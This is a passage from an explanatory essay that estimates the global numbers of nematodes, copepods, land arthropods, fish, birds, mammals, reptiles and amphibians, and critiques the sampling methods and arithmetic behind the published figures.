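A reasonable range for sea-floor meiofauna today is 7 × 10^19 to 3 × 10^20. The lower end is the total in the table. The upper end assumes that using logarithms gives only half the true mean and that corers and sieves lose half of the animals. The sea floor therefore probably has fewer nematodes than the soil, for which van den Hoogen and colleagues estimated 4.4 × 10^20 before any correction for losses. Tomasik's assumption that the numbers are comparable is right to within an order of magnitude, but it somewhat overstates the sea's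 share.

Reducing Suffering estimates that there are 1.8 × 10^19 marine gastrotrichs, tiny animals that glide on beating hairs. It applies a freshwater density of 50,000 per square metre to the whole ocean, though it says they probably do not live in the deepest parts. If nematodes are 90 percent of the animals on the ocean floor, as a passage quoted there claims, Ray's average density leaves only about 25,000 per square metre for all other groups combined. Gastrotrichs would then number a few times 10^18 at most.

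### Dividing biomass by body mass

There is another way to estimate a population, which needs no count of individuals:

number of animals = total biomass ÷ average mass of one animal

Krill, the shrimp-like crustaceans that whales eat, are easy to estimate because the adults are large and fairly uniform. Ray assumed 500 million tonnes of Antarctic krill at about a gram per animal, which gives 5 × 10^14 individuals. She doubled this to 10^15 to allow for krill in other oceans. Even if the true number were ten times higher, krill would be a tiny fraction of all marine crustaceans.

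Bar-On, Phillips and Milo applied the method to far smaller animals. In the table that Reducing Suffering reproduces, they estimate that there are 10^20 marine arthropods, with a total mass of 1 Gt of carbon, and 10^21 nematodes, with a total mass of 0.02 Gt. These figures imply that the average marine arthropod contains 500 times as much carbon as the average nematode.

Any error in the average body mass carries straight into the count. If the true mass is five times the assumed one, the true number is a fifth of the estimate. Dividing 0.02 Gt by 10^21 implies 0.02 micrograms of carbon per nematode, which looks too light beside other measurements:

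| Carbon in one animal | Source of the mass | Nematodes in 0.02 Gt of carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 micrograms | Implied by Bar-On, Phillips and Milo | 1 × 10^21 |
| 0.07 micrograms | Soil nematodes, at a tenth of fresh mass | 2.9 × 10^20 |
| 0.13 micrograms | Meiofauna at 4,000 m, Wei and colleagues | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| 0.25 micrograms | Meiofauna in shallow water, Wei and colleagues | 8 × 10^19 |

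The same total mass could therefore be anything from 8 × 10^19 to 10^21 worms. Rounding explains part of the mismatch, because Bar-On, Phillips and Milo give populations only to the nearest power of ten, so their 10^21 could be as low as 3.2 × 10^20. With that many worms, each would contain 0.06 micrograms of carbon, close to the soil value.

The total mass of 0.02 Gt of carbon may also be too low, because the soil nematodes mapped in 2019 alone have a fresh mass of 0.3 Gt, or roughly 0.03 Gt of carbon. For the sea floor, Wei and colleagues estimate 110 ± 48 million tonnes of living carbon and assign 12.9 percent of it, or 0.014 Gt, to meiofauna. Dividing this by their body masses of 0.13 to 0.25 micrograms gives 6 × 10^19 to 1.1 × 10^20 animals, in line with the sums over depth. This is more a consistency check than an independent estimate, because the masses and densities come from the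 same database.

### Copepods and other marine arthropods

Estimates of marine animal numbers differ most for the copepods that drift in open water. Reducing Suffering cites two books for a figure of about 10^18, while Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimate 10^20 marine arthropods, most of them copepods. The passages quoted from the two books don't show how 10^18 was calculated.

Milo Lab published a calculation of the higher figure in *Estimating the biomass of marine arthropods*. It starts with MAREDAT, a database of plankton measurements. Buitenhuis and colleagues had used this database to estimate the world's biomass of mesozooplankton, which are drifting organisms between 0.2 and 2 mm in size. They multiplied a characteristic concentration at each depth by the volume of the ocean at that depth. The median concentration gave 0.33 Gt of carbon and the mean gave 0.59 Gt. Milo Lab took the geometric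 mean of these two estimates, 0.44 Gt, and assigned about 80 percent of it to arthropods based on DNA from seawater.

Most of the nets used to collect these data had a 300-micrometre mesh. Such nets collect only 62 percent of the mass that 200-micrometre nets do, so Milo Lab divided the mass by 0.619 and got 0.56 Gt. Larger arthropods add another 0.4 Gt to the mass but very little to the count.

The last step is the weakest. Published values for the carbon in one copepod range from 0.15 to 100 micrograms, and Milo Lab used the logarithmic midpoint of about 4:

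5.6 × 10^14 g ÷ 4 × 10^-6 g = 1.4 × 10^20 copepods

Using the lightest copepod in the range would give an estimate of 3.7 × 10^21 animals, and using the heaviest would give 5.6 × 10^18. The midpoint of the range may also be far from the average mass. Suppose a haul contains 990 young copepods with 0.5 micrograms of carbon each and 10 large ones with 50 micrograms each. The average is about 1 microgram, but the logarithmic midpoint of the two sizes is 5 micrograms. Dividing the total of 995 micrograms by 5 would give 199 animals instead of 1,000.

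Ray instead worked from counts, adding up net samples from different depths to get 1.16 × 10^18 copepods and similar animals. But those nets had a 200-micrometre mesh, and she cites a comparison by Gallienne and Robins in which such nets caught only 7.08 percent of the animals, while the finest nets caught 99.13 percent. Most of those that escaped were larvae, juveniles and *Oithona*, a genus of very small copepods, so mesh size affects the count much more than the total mass. Ray raised her total to 8.09 × 10^18, although dividing 1.16 × 10^18 by 0.0708 gives 1.6 × 10^19.

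This correction shrinks the gap between the two methods from about a hundredfold to about ninefold. Milo Lab allows for an error of about a factor of ten in the biomass, which could account for the entire remaining gap. The uncorrected net count is much harder to defend, because if 1.16 × 10^18 animals made up 0.56 Gt of carbon, each would contain about 480 micrograms of carbon, nearly five times as much as the heaviest copepod in the published range.

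A total of 10^18 copepods would also be spread very thinly, with fewer than 3,000 under each square metre of ocean surface. One copepod per litre in just the top 10 metres of the sea would make 3.6 × 10^18, and Tomasik himself guesses on Reducing Suffering that there are many more than one per litre near the surface.

Some estimates are much higher. The website Plankton Safari assumed at least one copepod in each of the ocean's 1.35 × 10^21 litres. At 4 micrograms of carbon each, they would contain 5.4 Gt, more than twice the 2 Gt that Bar-On, Phillips and Milo give for all animals. That many copepods could exist only if their average mass were about ten times lower, which is possible if larvae greatly outnumber adults. Reducing Suffering also mentions a study that found 3 million copepods in a cubic metre. That must have been an exceptional swarm, because at that density, the copepods in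 just the top metre of the whole ocean would also exceed the 2 Gt estimate.

The evidence supports a range of about 10^19 to 10^21 copepods, with 10^20 as a reasonable middle value. That would make them about as numerous as the nematodes of the sea floor, and they could have more neurons in total. Ray cites a count of 400 neurons in a larval copepod and estimates 728 for an adult by scaling with length. She gives the larva's length as 55 micrometres but calculates with 0.55 mm; with 55 micrometres, the estimate would be about 7,300. At 400 neurons each, 1.4 × 10^20 copepods would have 5.6 × 10^22 neurons, about half of Ray's lower figure for all nematodes. At 7,300 each, they would have about 10^24, more than her higher figure.

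Researchers could settle most of the disagreement by sampling with fine-mesh nets from the surface to the deep sea, at sites across the open ocean. They would need to count and weigh the whole catch, including larvae, so that the number and the average mass came from the same animals. A world total of 1.4 × 10^20 copepods would mean an average of about 390,000 under each square metre of surface, while Ray's corrected count would mean about 45,000.

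## Counting insects and other land arthropods

Books and websites often put the number of insects alive at one time at 10^18. The figure comes from counts of animals in the soil at one English research station, and most of those animals were probably not insects.

C. B. Williams, who had run the entomology department at Rothamsted Experimental Station, published it in *The range and pattern of insect abundance* (1960). Reducing Suffering quotes the passage in full, so his arithmetic is easy to follow. As techniques improved, counts from the top few inches of Rothamsted's soil had risen from 20 million animals per acre to between 200 and 400 million. An acre is about 40 million square centimetres, which gives 5 to 10 animals under each square centimetre, or 50,000 to 100,000 per square metre. Williams took the land surface of the Earth as 50 million square miles, or 1.3 × 10^18 square centimetres.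 At about 6 animals per square centimetre, the total is

6 × 1.3 × 10^18 ≈ 8 × 10^18.

He thought this might be too high because so much land is cold, and judged the true number was probably between 10^17 and 10^19. He chose the logarithmic midpoint, 10^18, as a "working hypothesis". This is an eighth of the figure from his own measurements and implies fewer than 8,000 animals per square metre.

Williams does not seem to have given a reference for the counts. *Entomology Department* (Williams 1946) describes similar earlier work at Rothamsted. The soil samples measured only 3 by 4 inches, so each animal found represented about 520,000 per acre. A density of 200 to 400 million per acre would mean roughly 400 to 800 animals per sample. Numbers were low in winter and peaked around the middle of November, mainly because of springtails. Zoologists used to class springtails as insects, and the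 1960 article mentions them among the most numerous kinds. Tomasik suspects that Williams's total also included mites, relatives of spiders, because mites are so numerous in other soil surveys.

Later writers often repeated the 10^18 figure without these doubts. BioNumbers' *Estimated number of insects on earth at a given moment* takes it from the first page of Hölldobler and Wilson's *Journey to the Ants* (1994) and adds the comment "Better ref needed". *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022) traces how it was used to estimate the number of ants. Some writers assumed that 1 percent of insects were ants and got 10^16 ants, while others assumed 10 percent and got 10^17. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo also relied on Williams for their 2018 estimate of 10^18 land arthropods. Several estimates that seem separate therefore depend on data from the same English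 soil.

### Sampling soil, leaf litter and trees

Researchers usually extract soil arthropods with a heat funnel, known as a Tullgren or Berlese funnel. A technician puts a soil core on a mesh under a lamp. Over several days the soil dries from the top down, and the animals crawl away from the heat until they drop through the mesh into a jar of preservative. Dividing the count by the core's area gives a density. Eggs stay in the soil, as do animals that die before they reach the mesh. Flotation, which Rothamsted used, also recovers motionless animals.

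Fieldworkers can gather all the dead leaves inside a frame of known size on the forest floor and shake them through a coarse sieve. They pick out large animals by hand and leave the siftings in a mesh bag, from which small animals crawl into a container. Ants and termites are harder to count because most live in scattered nests. A small sample usually misses the nests, and one that includes a nest gives a very high density.

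Pitfall traps are cheaper. A pitfall trap is a cup sunk into the ground up to its rim, and it catches whatever walks into it. For animals that walk in straight lines, the expected catch is roughly

catch per day = animals per m² × metres walked per day × width of the cup in metres.

If there is one beetle per square metre and each walks 20 metres a day, a cup 10 cm wide catches about two beetles a day. If they walk 40 metres on a warmer day, it catches about four, although the population has not changed. The catch depends on both the number of animals and how much they move, so ecologists call it activity-density. It can show whether a population at one site is rising or falling if the animals' behaviour stays the same, but it cannot be multiplied by the area of a continent to estimate the total number of animals there.

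Traps for flying insects have the same problem. A light trap attracts moths from an unknown distance that varies with weather and moonlight. A flight trap, such as a tent of netting that guides insects up into a bottle, samples an unknown volume of air.

Canopy fogging gives a density because researchers blow insecticide into the trees and collect the animals that fall onto trays of known area. But some caterpillars grip the leaves so firmly that they die without falling, and fog released from the ground may not reach the treetops. Fayle and Klimes give an example from Borneo, where fogging at every level of the canopy yielded 806 ants per square metre of forest floor, while fogging there from the ground yielded only 40.

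### The 2023 estimate

*The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) used data from about 500 sites, whereas Williams used one. It drew on some 7,000 measurements from around 100 publications, many of them already compilations, and excluded counts per trap and studies that covered only part of the community. About 440 sites had data on arthropods in soil and leaf litter, and about 60 had data on arthropods above ground.

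They divided soil arthropods into mites, springtails, termites, ants and all others. They averaged each group's density over the sites in each biome, multiplied it by the biome's area, and added up the results. The total was 10^19 arthropods, with a range of 5 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^19. They got the range by adding up the lower limits for every group and biome, and then the upper limits, as if every estimate erred in the same direction. This made the range up to four times wider than random error alone would, and is more cautious than the method behind the 15 percent margin on the nematode map.

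The total is about 77,000 arthropods per square metre of land, in the middle of the Rothamsted range. Williams's first result of 8 × 10^18 was therefore very close, and his reduction to 10^18 made the estimate worse. Rothamsted's soil happens to be near the world average, which he could not have known. His argument about the cold was also mostly wrong. Ice sheets have almost no arthropods, but boreal forests have the highest average density of any biome, about 200,000 per square metre, while deserts have the lowest, about 1,000.

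Biomass is divided more evenly among the groups than the number of individuals is. Soil arthropods have a total dry mass of about 200 million tonnes (Mt), with a range of 100 to 400 Mt. Termites make up about 40 percent of this, and ants, mites and springtails make up about 10 percent each. Mites and springtails together are more than 95 percent of the individuals, but their average dry mass is only about 4 micrograms, compared with at least 300 micrograms for all other soil arthropods.

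Above ground, Rosenberg and colleagues estimate another 50 Mt, with a range of 20 to 100 Mt, and say it could be 200 Mt given the likely biases. The evidence is thin, and for tropical forests, which have the highest densities, they found only two studies of whole communities in the trees. As a check, they estimated that plant-eating arthropods grow about 300 Mt of new tissue a year and that predators eat about 500 Mt of arthropods of all kinds a year. Both figures are compatible with less than 100 Mt of plant-eaters alive at one time. For all land arthropods, they give a rounded estimate of 300 Mt, with a range of 100 to 500 Mt.

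The poor data on arthropods above ground hardly affect the head count, because these animals are mostly much larger and fewer than the mites and springtails in soil. Soil samples tend to come from rich countries and from seasons when animals are abundant, and they cover deserts and the small arthropods of cropland poorly. When the team grouped the sites by continental region as well as by biome, the estimate of total soil biomass changed by only about 10 percent, but this test cannot detect animals lost during extraction.

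The usual counts may also miss some groups, such as copepods. The review *Terrestrial crustaceans (Arthropoda, Crustacea)* cites a density of 54,400 to 93,600 copepods per square metre in a wet forest in British Columbia, comparable to the densities of springtails and mites there. Two German beech forests had fewer than 4,000 per square metre, so the Canadian density is probably exceptional.

### How many are insects

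If mites and springtails make up more than 95 percent of 10^19 soil arthropods, fewer than 5 × 10^17 are anything else, and these include spiders, centipedes, millipedes and woodlice as well as insects. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate 5 × 10^16 ants. They give no number for termites in the main text, but if a termite weighs about as much as their average ant, 0.84 milligrams dry, then 80 Mt of termites would be about 10^17 individuals. Adding the ants and termites gives a lower bound, so soil insects in the strict sense number roughly between 1.5 × 10^17 and 5 × 10^17.

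The number above ground depends on an average body mass that nobody has measured well. At 0.84 milligrams each, 50 Mt would be 6 × 10^16 animals, and at a tenth of that mass it would be 6 × 10^17. Adding the soil insects gives roughly 2 × 10^17 to 10^18 insects, or 2 to 10 percent of all land arthropods. Williams's 10^18 is therefore a reasonable upper figure for true insects, although he reached it by counting other animals and dividing by eight.

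The distinction matters for Shulman and Bostrom's total of 10^24 neurons, which treats all 10^19 animals as insects. With separate figures for the two kinds of animal, the sum looks like this:

| Group | Number alive | Neurons in one animal | Neurons in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mites and springtails | 10^19 | 5,800 | 6 × 10^22 |
| Insects | 2 × 10^17 to 10^18 | 2 × 10^5 | 4 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^23 |
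| Both | about 10^19 | | 1 × 10^23 to 2.6 × 10^23 |

The total is between a tenth and a quarter of Shulman and Bostrom's, and close to Ray's. The insects may have most of the neurons despite being a small share of the animals, so the poor data on animals above ground matter more for counting neurons than for counting animals.

Ray's estimate of 5,800 neurons is for a springtail, and it is probably too high for many mites. Reducing Suffering cites a brain diameter of 30 to 40 micrometres for a female dust mite. A ball 35 micrometres across has a volume of about 22,000 cubic micrometres, so each of 5,800 neurons, including its fibres, would have to fit in less than 4 cubic micrometres, about the volume of a ball 2 micrometres across.

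### The springtail census

Potapov, Guerra and colleagues (2023), in *Globally invariant metabolism but density-diversity mismatch in springtails*, counted springtails, one of the two dominant groups, in much more detail. They pooled 43,601 samples from 2,470 sites, many from the researchers' own archives, and had regional specialists check every dataset. They then used a random forest, like the one for nematodes, to predict densities for the whole land surface, which gave a total of about 2 × 10^18 springtails. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate 3 × 10^18, with a range of 1 to 6 × 10^18. They also find that about two-thirds of mites and springtails are mites, so 2 × 10^18 springtails would imply about 6 × 10^18 mites and springtails together. This supports the estimate of 10^19 to within a factor of two, although both studies rely largely on the same kinds of funnel.

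The two teams disagree more about mass. Potapov's team estimates about four times as much, because it calculated each animal's weight from the typical body length of its genus. Many of the studies behind the lower figure weighed whole communities, which is probably more reliable.

Springtails are most numerous in the far north. Their median density is about 131,000 per square metre in tundra, compared with 5,800 in tropical forest. Potapov and colleagues recorded more than a million per square metre at 12 tundra sites, with a maximum of about 2.2 million. Cold soils hold a large share of today's springtails, as they do of nematodes.

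About 55 percent of the samples date from June to August and only 8 percent from December to February, so the densities are close to a yearly peak. The team expects this to make little difference because most springtails survive the winter, but the Rothamsted counts varied considerably over the year. Two other errors probably make the total too low. Some cores did not reach the bottom of deep organic soils, and the team took logarithms of the densities before analysing them, which lowers the estimated mean, as it did for the sea floor.

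Potapov and colleagues also estimated how much energy springtails use. They calculated each animal's metabolic rate from its mass and the average soil temperature:

metabolic rate = constant × mass^0.759 × e^(−0.657/kT)

T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.6 × 10^-5 electronvolts per kelvin. Warming an animal from −5 °C to 25 °C multiplies its rate by about 17. Tropical springtails are also larger on average, and each uses about 20 times as much energy as a polar one. Tropical communities have about a twentieth of the biomass of tundra communities, so both use similar amounts of energy per square metre.

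Nobody measured this energy use directly, and the result depends on a general formula for insects and on yearly average temperatures. Still, the result suggests that a head count can exaggerate the difference between cold and warm climates. Cotra's calculation gives every animal the same 10^4 FLOP/s. If nervous systems do more computation per second when they are warmer, as their faster metabolism would suggest, a sparse population in a hot climate could add as much to the total she is estimating as a dense one in a cold climate.

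### The ant count

Heat funnels sample ants badly, so a separate estimate for ants is a useful check. In *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues (2022) estimated that there are 2 × 10^16 ants, or about 2.5 million for each living person. They used leaf-litter samples covering more than 26,800 square metres in total and added corrections for workers that stay in the nest and for ants in trees. They also compiled catches from pitfall traps but left them out of the global total because these measure activity rather than abundance. Ants were most abundant in the tropics, the opposite of the pattern in springtails, and their abundance varied sixfold among habitats.

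This count does not depend on Williams, and it is within a factor of three of the 5 × 10^16 ants that Rosenberg and colleagues estimate for soil and litter. Fayle and Klimes think the true number is higher still. One survey that included ants in the soil as well as the litter found about 1,000 per square metre in tropical forests, compared with 28 to 58 in the data used for this count. Better fogging would also find more ants in the canopy. On the other hand, ant specialists have probably favoured undisturbed places, where ants are more common.

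Even if there were 2 × 10^17 ants, ten times the published total, they would be only 2 percent of land arthropods. Such an undercount would matter more for estimates of neurons. If an ant has as many neurons as a fruit fly, that many ants would have 4 × 10^22 neurons, nearly as many as all the mites and springtails in the table above.

### Whether recent declines make today's count too low

Many insect populations have shrunk in recent decades. In the best-known study, the mass of flying insects caught in traps in 63 protected areas in Germany fell by 76 percent over 27 years. *Insect Decline*, a review, describes this study and the criticism of its methods, along with an American study that found no overall change.

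A broader analysis by van Klink, Bowler and colleagues (2023), *Disproportionate declines of formerly abundant species underlie insect loss*, found a slower decline. It combined 106 long-term studies of insects, spiders, mites and springtails on land. Numbers fell by an average of 1.49 percent a year (95 percent interval 0.79 to 2.18 percent), and the species that had been most abundant declined fastest. Most of the sites were in Europe and North America. Data from elsewhere showed no trend, probably because there was too little to detect one, and van Klink and colleagues warn against applying their average to the whole world.

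If the rate had applied everywhere for t years, the population t years ago would have been today's divided by 0.9851^t. The table shows the effect of this assumption and two others, each applied to all land arthropods.

| Assumed loss | Share remaining | Former number ÷ present number | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49 percent a year for 30 years | 64 percent | 1.6 | 0.20 |
| 1.49 percent a year for 50 years | 47 percent | 2.1 | 0.33 |
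| 1.49 percent a year for 100 years | 22 percent | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| The German decline of 76 percent | 24 percent | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| All arthropods gone from 55 percent of the land | 45 percent | 2.2 | 0.35 |

The last row uses the share of ice-free land that people have modified, which Fayle and Klimes put at 55 percent, and assumes that density was once the same everywhere. It is deliberately extreme. The Weizmann Institute's press release about the 2023 estimate, *Answering a Question That Has Bugged Ecologists for Decades* (2023), does report far fewer arthropods on farmland than in woods in the same climate. But Potapov and colleagues found 15,000 to 25,000 springtails per square metre in temperate fields, about the same as in temperate woods and grassland. After they adjusted for sampling month and method, farming seemed to reduce springtails by at most 40 percent.

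Long records suggest that some losses came before most monitoring began. In *Ninety-year trends reveal sharpest insect declines in the mid-twentieth century*, Neff, Bollmann and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the number of butterfly and deadwood beetle species in Switzerland from 1930 to 2021. The number of butterfly species per 25 km² square fell by 12 percent over the whole period but rose by 6.5 percent over the last four decades. A study that started in the 1980s would have missed the earlier fall. However, the number of species can change much less than the number of individuals.

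A century of decline is too short to affect an average over 540 million years, but ecologists took their samples during it, so today's count may be a poor baseline for the time before modern farming. Rosenberg and colleagues' data come from the whole of the last century, so their total already includes some of the earlier abundance. Doubling their upper limit to 4 × 10^19 allows for a moderate decline or for animals lost during extraction. Land arthropods before modern farming then probably numbered between 5 × 10^18 and 4 × 10^19. The top of that range is a fifth of the lowest estimate for soil nematodes.

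## Counting fish, birds, mammals and other vertebrates

About 10^15 vertebrates are alive at one time, and nearly all of them are fish. Birds and wild mammals each number around 10^11, and the highest estimates for reptiles and amphibians together come to a fifth of the number of fish. The accuracy of the vertebrate total therefore depends mainly on the fish count. Most of the fish are small species that live in the mesopelagic zone, between 200 and 1,000 metres down.

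### Fish of the middle depths

The older way to estimate the density of these fish is to tow a net and divide the catch by the volume of water sampled, which is the area of the net's mouth multiplied by the distance towed. This estimate is too low because the fish can sense the net coming and swim out of its way.

Scaling up from a catch can also introduce errors. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Bristlemouth dominance* (2019) describes how a catch of about 4,000 fish led to an estimate of quadrillions (10^15 or more) of bristlemouths, which may be the most numerous vertebrates. It gives a density of 1 to 12 fish per cubic metre and puts the mesopelagic zone at 20 percent of the ocean's volume. The zone would then hold 2.7 × 10^17 cubic metres of water and, at even the lowest density, 2.7 × 10^17 fish. At a tenth of a gram each, they would weigh 27 billion tonnes, more than any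 estimate for all mesopelagic fish. A total of 10^15 requires only one bristlemouth per 270 cubic metres.

The newer method uses sound. A ship's echosounder sends a pulse downwards, and anything that differs acoustically from water, above all the gas in a fish's swimbladder, reflects some of it. *Sounding out life in the deep using acoustic data from ships* describes the calculation that follows:

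fish per m² = total echo from the water under each m² ÷ echo from one fish

Multiplying the number of fish by the weight of one fish gives the biomass. For example, if the total echo is 4 × 10^-5 square metres of reflecting area per square metre of sea, and one fish has a reflecting area of 2 × 10^-6 square metres, there are 20 fish under each square metre. Over 3 × 10^14 square metres of deep ocean, that makes 6 × 10^15 fish, or 6 billion tonnes if each weighs a gram.

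The weak point is the echo from one fish, which varies with species, size and depth. Many mesopelagic fish have no gas in their swimbladders, or no swimbladder at all, and reflect little sound. Milo Lab assumed that half of the fish had swimbladders. If the true share is 5 percent and the others reflect almost nothing, the same echo would come from nearly ten times as many fish. Echoes from other animals can make the estimate too high. Siphonophores, relatives of jellyfish that often carry a gas-filled float, return strong echoes, and they are so fragile that nets hardly ever bring them up. *A deep learning-based model for automatic identification of mesopelagic organisms* describes them as a major source of uncertainty and proposes counting them with cameras inside the trawl.

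Researchers made a mistake of the first kind near Antarctica, where echoes weaken towards the continent. In earlier studies, they took this to mean that there were fewer fish. In *Large mesopelagic fish biomass in the Southern Ocean resolved by acoustic properties* (2022), Dornan, Fielding and colleagues worked out the echo of each dominant species separately and combined these with net catches. On one set of assumptions, they estimated 274 million tonnes of mesopelagic fish in the Southern Ocean.

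Recent acoustic estimates of the world's mesopelagic fish biomass are more than ten times the old net-based ones, according to *Target Strength and swimbladder morphology of Mueller's pearlside (Maurolicus muelleri)*. The acoustic estimates have fallen over time. *Multiple Approaches to the Trophic Role of Mesopelagic Fish* lists successive figures of 11 to 15 billion tonnes, 3.8 to 8.3 billion and 2.4 billion. *Swimbladder morphology masks Southern Ocean mesopelagic fish biomass* gives the full range in the literature as 1 to 19.5 billion tonnes.

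Dividing these biomass figures by an average body mass gives the number of fish. The lowest biomass, at 10 g per fish, gives 10^14, and the highest, at 1 g per fish, gives 2 × 10^16, close to Ray's upper figure of 2.8 × 10^16. A biomass of 2.4 billion tonnes, at 2 g per fish, gives 1.2 × 10^15. So 10^15 is a sensible central value, but the true number could easily be ten times higher or lower.

### Birds

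Thanks to birdwatchers, birds are the most thoroughly counted large group of wild animals. *Global abundance estimates for 9,700 bird species* (Callaghan, Nakagawa and Cornwell, 2021) combined population estimates from professional surveys of 724 species with eBird data on nearly all species. eBird is a database to which volunteers submit lists of the birds they have seen. The average number of a species per list shows where it is common, but not how many there are, because a large white bird in the open is easier to notice than a small brown one in a hedge.

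The researchers used the surveyed species to find how density relates to the average number of birds per eBird list. For the other species, they predicted density from the lists and from body size, colour, flock size and conservation status, which affect how easily people see a bird. They then multiplied each species' density by the area it occupies to estimate its population, and the total was about 50 billion birds. When they left out each surveyed species in turn and predicted its average density from the rest, the R² was 0.48. Errors in eBird also affect the estimates. For example, the ivory-billed woodpecker is widely regarded as extinct, but its estimated population was above zero because the database contained sightings of it.

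In 1997 Gaston and Blackburn estimated that there were 200 to 400 billion birds, four to eight times Callaghan and colleagues' headline figure of 50 billion. Callaghan and colleagues write that their result "corresponds well" with the earlier estimate, but only their mean, 428 billion, is close to it. The 50 billion figure is their median. The mean is far higher because they simulated a range of possible populations for each species, with a long upper tail.

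Talis, Che-Castaldo and Lynch (2023), in *Difficulties in summing log-normal distributions for abundance and potential solutions*, reanalysed the data and traced much of the spread in the world total to how the estimates were added. Callaghan's team had sorted each species' simulated values from lowest to highest before adding them up. This makes the median of the total equal the sum of the species' medians, but it treats all 9,700 estimates as too high together or too low together. The resulting standard deviation was 17 times that from unsorted addition. Talis and colleagues also argue that the median is often the better summary when the spread comes from measurement error. The mean rises with uncertainty, so a stable population would seem to shrink as surveys improved. By that argument, the mean of 428 billion only weakly supports the old estimate.

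Part of the gap comes from which birds are counted. Reducing Suffering notes that the 1997 figure seems to cover all birds, while a 2003 estimate by Gaston and colleagues covers only breeding birds and comes to 87 billion (range 39 to 134 billion). Professional surveys are mostly done in the breeding season, so the 50 billion is probably also closer to a count of breeding adults. Suppose each pair raises three young, and deaths through the year bring the five birds back to two by the next spring. The average over the year is then about 3.3 birds per pair, or 1.6 times the number of breeders. That would raise 50 billion to 80 billion and 87 billion to 140 billion, both still below 200 billion.

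Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of study sites. Gaston and Blackburn extrapolated from densities measured in small areas, and the 2003 paper acknowledges that "few ecologists intentionally pick 'poor' study sites". It places the true number at the lower end of earlier estimates. Surveys can also miss birds. *Reassessment of French breeding bird population sizes using citizen science* found that an earlier method, which made no allowance for undetected birds, gave lower numbers for up to 65 percent of species. A range of 50 to 400 billion birds allows for both sources of error, with about 100 billion the most likely value.

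### Wild mammals

Conservationists have estimated the total populations of several hundred mammal species, most of them large or threatened. In *The global biomass of wild mammals*, Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023) collected such estimates for 392 land species and divided each by the area of suitable habitat to get an average density. They then trained a statistical model to predict density from body mass, diet, taxonomic group, conservation status and, for the larger species, range size. For each of the 4,413 other species, they multiplied the predicted density by the range and the average body mass. Land mammals totaled about 22 million tonnes, with a 95 percent interval of 13 to 38 million. Marine mammals, tallied directly from population reports, added about 40 million.

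The model's typical error for a single species was a factor of about 5.5, or about 10 in the version used for mammals under 1 kg. As with the nematode map, random errors largely cancel in the total, but a bias would remain. Small, common, wide-ranging mammals also have the fewest population reports.

This matters more for numbers than for mass. Species under 1 kg make up more than 95 percent of individuals but only a fifth of the mass, and bats alone are two-thirds of individuals. A fifth of 22 million tonnes is 4.4 million tonnes, so if these small mammals weigh 40 g on average, there are about 1.1 × 10^11 of them. Greenspoon and colleagues left out house mice and the two common species of rat, which would add to this number. Reducing Suffering quotes a guess of 285 million wild mammals in Britain in spring, or 1,400 per square kilometre. At that density, the world's ice-free land would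 have 1.9 × 10^11. Tomasik's range for mammals goes up to 10^12.

Santini, Berzaghi and Benítez-López objected that the population reports were inconsistent and that the stated uncertainty was too small. They proposed multiplying locally measured densities by the area of each species' range, which gave 55 million tonnes for only 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answered in *Reply to Santini et al* that ten large, closely monitored species made up about 85 percent of that mass, and that their numbers were impossible. The method gave ten times as many blue wildebeest as experts accept and 20 eastern grey kangaroos for every person in Australia. The 2023 paper estimated 20 million of these kangaroos, fewer than one per person.

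The wildebeest shows how large the bias from rich study sites can be, because its true population is well known. Nobody can check springtail or nematode densities this way. The bias is probably smaller for soil animals, which live almost everywhere and do not gather in herds, but it may still raise the totals.

### Reptiles and amphibians

The counts of reptiles and amphibians are the least certain. These animals hide in leaf litter, burrows and treetops, and they may be active only on warm or wet days. Researchers often mark out small squares of forest floor and search them by hand. The results that Reducing Suffering has collected from tropical and subtropical forests differ enormously:

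| Site | Animals | Number per km² |
|---|---|---|
| Kalakad-Mundanthurai reserve, India | Reptiles | 10,240 |
| El Verde, Puerto Rico | Reptiles | 3,500,000 |
| Western Ghats, India | Frogs and toads | 14,900 |
| Southern Taiwan | Amphibians | 35,000 to 102,400 |
| Costa Rica and Panama | Amphibians and lizards | 75,000 to 360,000 |
| El Verde, Puerto Rico | Amphibians | 2,230,000 |

The reptile density in Puerto Rico is about 340 times that in India. The Indian figure comes from 5-by-5-metre plots with an average of one reptile per four plots, so missing an occasional animal would change it noticeably. Island lizards can also live at unusually high densities where they have few predators or competitors.

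Tomasik multiplied densities of 10^4 to 10^6 per square kilometre by 14.5 million square kilometres of tropical forest and woodland, which gives about 10^11 to 10^13 reptiles and the same range for amphibians. He raised both upper limits to 10^14 to allow for the rest of the world. Applying the Puerto Rican reptile density to all of this tropical land would give 5 × 10^13 reptiles. But that density comes from one forest on one island, and there is no good reason to think that the Congo or the Amazon has as many lizards per square metre, so the upper half of the range looks unlikely.

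### How vertebrates compare with nematodes

| Group | Alive at one time | Largest source of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 10^14 to 2 × 10^16 | Echo and weight of one fish |
| Reptiles | 10^11 to 10^14 | Few and very different plots |
| Amphibians | 10^11 to 10^14 | Few and very different plots |
| Wild mammals | 10^11 to 10^12 | Bats and other small species |
| Wild birds | 5 × 10^10 to 4 × 10^11 | Breeding adults or all birds |

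Soil and the sea floor together hold about 10^21 nematodes, roughly a million for every vertebrate. Even if there were 2 × 10^16 fish, there would be 50,000 nematodes for each one. A count of individual animals can leave out vertebrates because their number is far smaller than the rounding error in the nematode estimate.

A count weighted by neurons must still include fish. If each fish has 5 million neurons, as a zebrafish does, 10^15 fish have about a sixtieth as many neurons as all nematodes, and 2 × 10^16 fish have a third as many, so the error in acoustic estimates of fish numbers matters a good deal. Estimates of animal biomass or suffering must include vertebrates too. Vertebrates are also useful for studying the past, because bones fossilise far more often than worms do, and palaeontologists have estimated how many *Tyrannosaurus* were alive at one time.

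### Human effects on vertebrate numbers

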